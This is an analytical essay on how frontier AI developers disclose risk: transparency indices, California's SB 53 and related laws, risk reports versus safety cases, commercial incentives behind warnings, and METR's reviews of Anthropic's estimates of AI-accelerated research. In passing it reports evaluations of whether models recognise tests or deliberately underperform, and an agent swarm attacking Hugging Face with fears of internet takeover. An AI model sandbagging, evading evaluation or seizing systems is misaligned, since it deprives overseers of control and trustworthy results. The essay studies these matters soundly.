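Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's testers had examined the model. The safety results appeared weeks after the release, and until then the public could not tell what Google had tested for or what it had found. Transformer noted that some people thought Google had kept its word, because the White House commitments did not specifically require a card to appear with the model, and they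 may be right. (The article's writer disclosed that their partner worked at Google DeepMind.) OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and it published none for GPT-4.1.

Google now publishes faster. Kavukcuoglu announced its current frontier model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September 2026, and announced in a second post on 13 October that it was open to everyone. Dragan and Popa published an account of its safety two hours later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, begins with an executive summary of about three pages. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has eight parts, including one on independent external testing and one on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms.

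The lapse with Gemini 2.5 Pro was not isolated. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main model. The scores are based on indicators covering what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices. The researchers collected the information on the other six, including Anthropic, with some help from AI agents whose findings they reviewed by hand.

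| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025 with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

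The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in behaviour. In 2024 companies could earn points for information they released specially for the index, which accounted for much of that year's rise. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, most of the companies that appeared in both years scored lower, with Meta down 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, and some had stopped publishing things they used to publish. (One of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

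The index measures openness, which is only loosely related to danger. IBM's score of 95 does not show that its models are safer than Anthropic's, and a company could score well on many indicators with a document that few people could understand. The original list of indicators did cover whether a developer described its risks in terms a layperson could understand. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

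### What the law now requires

In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach for California, in which the state would require developers to publish information and would support independent checks on it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and applies from January 2027. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice.

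| | What developers must publish | What they may leave out | False or misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Their safety framework and, no later than the release of each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and any part outside evaluators played | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they can | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
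| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The AI Act allows fines for misleading information given to the European Commission on request |

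SB 53 would probably have prevented the Gemini 2.5 Pro delay, because a large developer can no longer release a new frontier model before summarising its risks. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Google's promptness in 2026 is voluntary. A developer can meet the Californian duty with its system card, so it need not write a new document. California requires publication to be clear and conspicuous, but that seems to concern where a document appears more than how it reads. None of the three sets of rules requires a version for lay readers.

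California's ban on misleading statements is the strongest reason to trust what a developer publishes there, but it probably won't cover the fault Simula described. A summary can contain only true statements and still leave readers less worried about risk than they should be, and a company could often defend its choice of emphasis as reasonable.

Holding a company to its own framework is also difficult. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a single fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks in their study against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at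 8%, and the median was 18%. Many of the companies say only that they "may consider" a step as significant as pausing development, a promise that they could hardly break and that citizens can't rely on.

Developers must send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but the public does not see them. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use or what they should make public. They propose a list of questions, several of which anyone could understand. These include whether the models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees can use the models. Developers would publish high-level or redacted answers and send the sensitive details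 to regulators and trusted outsiders. The researchers concede that an honest answer about autonomy might damage a company's reputation, which is a reason to expect few companies to answer voluntarily.

### Risk reports or safety cases

The form of a document affects the people who write it, so more disclosure is not always better. A company could publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* against making safety cases the centre of what companies publish. It would prefer a risk report that gathers all the significant evidence for and against danger. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views of the risk, and dangers that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

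Redwood's main worry is motivated reasoning. Researchers asked to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so, and their employer will want the case to look as good as possible. Redwood expects that the company would very likely carry on even if the case failed. Experts also disagree widely about the danger, so the underlying evidence is more useful to them than one company's verdict. Checking that a company has followed its own policy is not enough either, because the policies are so weak and vague.

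Redwood itself raises a serious objection to risk reports. A company that wants to build something that could be dangerous should have to show that it is safe. The evidence will be sparse, and the company can hide what looks bad or avoid looking for it. A risk report may then conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to proceed. In a safety case, the same lack of evidence means that the company has failed to show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop.

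Redwood agrees about where the burden of proof lies, but argues that companies would write bad safety cases and that complaints about their quality would not make anyone stop. It wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it. It also wants reviewers with no financial ties to the company to comment on the report and its redactions.

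One reader commented on the article that calling the document a risk report would do little to make its writers more candid. Anthropic's August document partly supports this. It is called a risk report, but it mainly claims that various risks are low or likely to be mitigated, as a safety case would. Its list of ways the company could be wrong is closer to what Redwood wants. On balance, Redwood seems right about what experts need, since they can draw their own conclusions from the evidence but cannot recover evidence that a company left out.

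A citizen also needs a conclusion about the level of risk. Redwood would accept a report that made no specific claim about this, but most people could do nothing with a large collection of evidence alone.

### Starting from the audience

Allison-Hope and Wallace suggest reconciling these needs by no longer expecting one document to serve everyone. Investors want to know how AI affects a company's finances, governments how it affects society, and civil society groups how it affects people's rights and well-being. Researchers want technical detail, such as benchmark scores, that is unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. In financial reporting, information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions, so what is material depends on the reader.

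Neither the Anthropic card nor the OpenAI card does well on that test for a citizen. Both summaries are mainly shorter versions of the technical document and keep its order and many of its terms. A summary written for voters might begin with the worst outcome the company considers plausible, how likely it thinks that outcome is, and what would change its mind. Allison-Hope and Wallace would also want to know which managers and board members are responsible for the risk. A summary for users would put the tendency to guess and the willingness to repeat a business's falsehoods near the top.

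A separate version for the public is also risky, because it gives the company another chance to choose what people see. OpenAI's web overview is a small example, since it leaves out the sentence about the limits of the alignment tests. The technical document therefore has to remain available so that someone with the time and knowledge can compare the two.

Allison-Hope and Wallace also ask for comparability, which means standard topics and formats that let readers compare companies. In the September cards, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its model's misalignment as "low", while OpenAI rated its model's skill at hacking as "Critical". Someone who saw only those two words would conclude that OpenAI's model was far more dangerous, even though the companies were rating different things. In its own summary, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber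 capabilities of any model it had released.

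## What do developers gain by playing risks down or up?

Developers choose the words that describe their models' risks, such as "low" and "Critical", and have a financial stake in how people interpret them. Playing risks down can keep customers buying and regulators away. Playing them up can also be profitable, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. A company can do both at once by saying little about the harm its product might do this year and a lot about what later models might do to the world.

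### Why a developer might play risks down

A finding that a product does harm can reduce its sales and lead to new rules. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that AI companies may therefore avoid looking for such findings or publicising them. The risk of being sued is another reason, because a company's logs of how people use its models can reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, all of which could help someone suing the company. AI developers already faced nearly 30 copyright suits when the study appeared.

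Companies are mostly positive about AI when they report to investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which US companies use to report important events. Around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. That is fairly unsurprising, since companies often use the form to announce deals and new products, but an investor who relied on those filings would have learned little about what could go wrong.

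A share offering can give a developer more reason to play risks down. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. At that price, the 956 million shares that the company itself was selling were worth about $79 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A frightening disclosure that autumn could have cost Anthropic and its earlier investors a great deal of money.

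Lawyers may still advise developers to be candid. US rules require a company selling shares to disclose risks to the investment, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out a serious one. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that developers who publish their safety practices and let outsiders verify them would have some protection against lawsuits about safety. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's offering document (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A section that long may help the company in court, but few voters will read it.

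### Why a developer might play risks up

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, describes how alarm can appeal to customers: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and that the people warning about them may not mean to advertise. Investors may react the same way as customers. In a discussion among TechCrunch editors, Kirsten Korosec suggested that the market might value a company more highly because its models seem dangerous, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

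Fear can also lead to rules that hurt competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the heads of both companies want regulation and independent testing before release. A large company can spread the cost of testing over far more sales than a small one. Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have a further difficulty because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have copies. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) observes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

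California's current law gives little support to the suspicion that large developers play up risks to get rules that burden smaller rivals, since its strictest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Compulsory testing could burden smaller rivals more, depending on which models it covered and who paid for it.

A slowdown might suit the leading companies as well. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was then beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. The leading company usually has the least to lose from a slowdown. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests another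 motive, that investors may not want companies to spend billions on ever larger models.

Developers acknowledge some of this interest openly. Amodei writes that Anthropic wants to succeed commercially while building carefully, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. If they do, a developer can profit from a reputation for worrying about AI.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people. Anthropic and OpenAI deny that they are acting for show. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

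### Four ways to manage information about risk

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall use the history of industries such as tobacco, drugs and chemicals to sort these tactics into four kinds. A company can influence what people research, see and believe, and what it admits. Others have drawn the same comparison. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) covers a report that accuses AI companies of "corporate capture", meaning that public bodies come to serve a company's interests.

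AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* recounts how tobacco companies spent decades producing research meant to cast doubt on the harm from smoking. AI companies can influence research more subtly, and without setting out to mislead anyone, because they have so much of the money and data that their choice of questions shapes what gets studied. Strauss, Moure and colleagues, discussed below, tried to measure this effect.

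The tobacco companies also held back their own evidence until lawsuits forced them to release it, after decades of damage to public health, as Bommasani and colleagues describe. In AI, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that some developers publish nothing about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use, although data centres are straining the electricity supply. Withholding these figures is much less serious than hiding the effects of smoking. Nobody has shown that an AI developer is hiding proof of harm on that scale, but before the lawsuits, the public did not know what evidence the tobacco companies had either.

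Drug companies have made their own claims look independent. Merck's staff and hired writers drafted papers about its painkiller Vioxx, and the company then recruited academics to appear as authors. In the nearest AI case, AI Frontiers cites reports that Meta quietly entered a specially tuned model, different from the one it released, in a public ranking of model ability. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. The ranking did not concern catastrophic risk, but readers of safety results have the same problem if they cannot be sure which model was tested.

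Finally, a company can deny a risk or say nothing about it. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Few AI companies deny risks, but many don't mention them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Experts in a related survey had given such developers much of the responsibility for dealing with AI's risks.

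The sample contains only companies that had shares on the stock market in December 2025, so it leaves out several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Both of them discuss misalignment at length. And silence in a public document is weak evidence of what a company knows, since it may be managing a risk that it has not mentioned. (An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the analysis.)

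### What corporate research leaves out

Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as false information, bad medical or financial advice, and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these subjects, and the researchers conclude that the companies "severely neglect" them.

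The figure for the universities was only 6%, however, and the size of the gap varies. The table gives some of the study's counts, each as a share of all the generative AI papers from the same group. When people from several institutions wrote a paper, each institution gets part of the credit.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
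| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Companies wrote relatively little about medicine and misinformation, but they gave twice as large a share of their papers as the universities did to false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. This fits quite well with the idea that companies study the faults that lose them business and leave others alone. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and flattery, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

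The method limits these conclusions in several ways. A keyword search misses papers that use other words. The researchers left out system cards, where companies report some of their persuasion tests, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. The data also stop in March 2025, before the release of most models that people now use. Companies gave a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12%, though they concentrated on testing and aligning models before release.

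A count of papers also cannot establish a motive. Strauss, Moure and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to profit and partly to a philosophy that puts existential risk first, and someone who sincerely holds that philosophy might neglect everyday harms without a financial motive. Two of the researchers, Strauss and O'Reilly, have themselves argued publicly that competition for markets, not rogue models, drives the risks that companies should disclose (*AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, 2025).

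Universities may avoid these subjects simply because the companies have the data. To learn whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, researchers need to see how it behaves over months of real conversations. The study recommends giving approved researchers access to these records, with legal protection for companies that provide them.

AI companies may also discourage unwelcome research by their own staff. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months, and that several people believed the company had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. One who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI.

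OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it was putting AI into the world, it had to build solutions as well as publish research. A spokesperson said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

Much of WIRED's account relied on unnamed people, and outsiders cannot compare what the team published with what it might have published, so the departures are not fair grounds for concluding that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding. But Kwon's reply does not remove the conflict of interest. A company that sells AI and also wants to manage its effects has reasons to prefer some research questions to others, and its economists know that the company pays their salaries.

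### Are the warnings marketing?

Over about two weeks in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models so far, and filed confidentially for share offerings. Stan (2026) noted the tension in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call within hours. Anthropic published its offering document six weeks later.

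Many people concluded that the warnings were advertising. If they were, they should look different from sincere ones in several ways:

| | Sincere warnings | Warnings made mainly for gain |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Began before the speaker had anything to sell | Began, or became louder, when there was something to sell |
| Cost | The speaker gives something up | The speaker asks for measures that cost others more |
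| Other people | Those with no stake are worried too | The worry comes mainly from the companies |
| Audience | Investors and the public get the same account | Each gets the account that suits the company |

The timing of Amodei's concerns about AI risk suggests they are sincere, because they began too early to have been invented for a share offering in 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points to a 62-page discussion from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he worried that competition between companies would become an arms race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also mentions work on AI risk from 2016.

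The old beliefs do not explain why the warnings became much louder this year. Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. The September essay gives two reasons for the change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

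Those are serious reasons, but Anthropic's commercial position changed over much the same period, so the dates alone don't show how much each influenced what it said. A warning's closeness to a model release is even weaker evidence, because Anthropic released new models in June, September and November, and almost anything it said this year would have been close to one of them. Closeness to a first share offering is harder to dismiss as coincidence, because a company has only one.

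How much the warnings hurt developers' business is more disputed. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines learned long ago not to raise fears about their own product, because doing so is worse for business than saying nothing. By that reasoning, a developer that talks about disaster is hurting itself. Any damage was hard to see in November, when investors paid more than expected for Anthropic's shares, though they might have paid even more without the warnings.

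Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only the first, which gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The other two depend on agreement across the industry and between governments. Amodei says that coordination would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible way to win support, but it makes the proposal weak evidence of sincerity, because a company worried only about its profits could propose the same thing. OpenAI's pause in training is better evidence, since idle researchers and computers cost money even for a short time.

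Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, believes that Amodei is sincere and asks for something more expensive, a law making companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Others could then run the same model without paying its developer, so developers would presumably have less reason to spend billions on being first. But Amodei could refuse for honest reasons. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, and a person who fears AI-designed weapons would not want to publish the weights.

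Some former employees have risked or given up more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. These sacrifices are good evidence that the former employees believe what they say, but weaker evidence of what the executives who stayed believe, even if both groups describe the danger in similar terms.

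People outside the companies share much of the worry. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, both now warn about its dangers, and Hinton left Google to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them and runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

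Researchers who don't work for AI companies also have something to gain from warnings, which can make their field seem more important. Their agreement doesn't prove that the danger is real, but it shows that the idea has plenty of support among people who will earn nothing from Anthropic's shares.

Some people who warn about AI risk are openly hostile to Anthropic. On the day the company set its share price, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, signed the statement and published its own, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). These critics take the danger at least as seriously as Anthropic does, and they were trying to discredit its reputation for safety just before the share sale, so it is hard to see them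 as part of a marketing campaign for the company.

The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on science and technology, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Associated Press notes that AI has been driving American economic growth and that Trump has made deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success. Almost everyone in this argument has an interest, so having one isn't enough to discredit an opinion.

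The companies do worst at giving every audience the same account. The two descriptions of Anthropic's offering document differ widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, drew attention to its warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document closely and thought that it played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly, and treated most failures of alignment as ordinary business problems. Both can be right, because a frightening phrase in 93 pages can leave the overall impression of the document unchanged.

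Estimates also vary with who makes them and what period they cover. 凤凰网 reports that in September one of Anthropic's heads of alignment put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. A month earlier the company had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". Both statements can be true, since the company was assessing models it already had and the employee was guessing about a decade of future ones. But it would be reasonable for an investor to take comfort from the company's rating and for a voter to be horrified by the employee's estimate.

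What Anthropic tells the public and what it tells investors differ most awkwardly on AI that builds better AI. Amodei told the public in September that developers must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in October that it is central to the business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has argued that one company stopping alone would achieve little. That may be true, and its leaders may believe their warnings, but they have asked the public to help slow this work while asking investors for $79 billion to continue it.

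## How did one finding change between a company's private report and the news?

The plans Anthropic described to investors depend partly on how much AI is already speeding up the company's research. During 2026, Anthropic, METR and the press each gave several answers, and enough of the wording is public to compare them. Faster AI research leaves everyone else less time to prepare for stronger models. The amount of speedup also helps determine whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own capability thresholds.

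### February: a survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the employees surveyed believed it could.

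METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, describes how the company arrived at "none". Five of the 16 had first chosen an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR's more accurate version was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not directly answered.

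Even the 15 clear answers were weak evidence that the risk was very low. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%". It also thought the survey's framing might have influenced the answers, because the questions were about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR distrusted such surveys in general, partly because the programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

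METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people merely chose the direction, progress could still become much faster, with many of the same dangers.

METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so. A journalist could accurately have written either that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk or that METR found Anthropic's case inadequate, but either headline alone would have left out half of the finding.

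METR left the miscounted answer out of the issues in its updated review, expecting Anthropic to correct it, but recommended that people read the original review.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was discussing speed as well as replacement. It told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross the company's threshold on automated research.

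METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private report to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. So the public wording, "less than two", was literally true of that indicator, but only by 1.5%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, because nobody could measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3, and had no way of knowing that the company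 thought it might already have passed 2.

Anthropic had a reason for writing "not yet", since it suspected that its estimate was too high. But it could have published both the estimate and the suspicion, which were both in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". By then the milder wording had been public for 83 days. An earlier check was possible. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

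News stories in August could draw only on the public wording. Benzinga kept the limit of two. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the subject in a bullet point, as "signs of acceleration in models' ability to conduct automated research and development". Anthropic had said something slightly different, that its own research was going faster. Axios also described the danger as misuse "in the wrong hands", whereas the threshold concerns a pace of progress that could be dangerous no matter who has the models.

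### What METR was able to examine

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as its review of the August report. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

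METR called the access to internal data "unprecedented", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). The data included:

- test scores for unreleased models;
- measurements from several stages of training, and the computing power used;
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work;
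- forecasts of how a future model would perform.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR did not ask to try those models and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR therefore studied records and people's accounts of the strongest models. This method is appropriate for measuring a trend, but it did not let METR test for itself what the models could do.

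Including scores for unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old pace. The scores for unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

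Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI devised the index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

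| Calculation | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A year at 1.9 times the old rate brings almost two years' worth of earlier progress, while a rate of 1.1 times is hardly a change. The confidence interval stays well above 1, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. According to Brinsa, METR said that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

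METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. A fairly slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it is. The benchmark figures are decent evidence of an acceleration but weak evidence that it was twofold. For the twofold estimate, METR also relied on material it could not publish.

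It is even harder to establish how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It subjectively estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

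As Benzinga described the August statement, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared the pace of improvement with an earlier period. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, assuming the effects add up. METR's estimate for October therefore doesn't directly contradict "not yet by a factor of 2". But the threshold requires only that automated research plausibly account for much of the doubling, and 80% is a lot more than that.

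METR also collected a far higher estimate from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, where staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, in keeping with its doubts about the February survey. One researcher said they were trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to program, but a person can write an experiment in minutes and still wait weeks for the training run.

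### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

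The cuts especially affect METR's outlook. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. A citizen wondering how quickly things might change next year would probably care more about METR's conclusion than about the exact value of the index, but has less evidence for judging it.

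Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to fit it together. This is a reason not to treat the redacted material as withheld proof.

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

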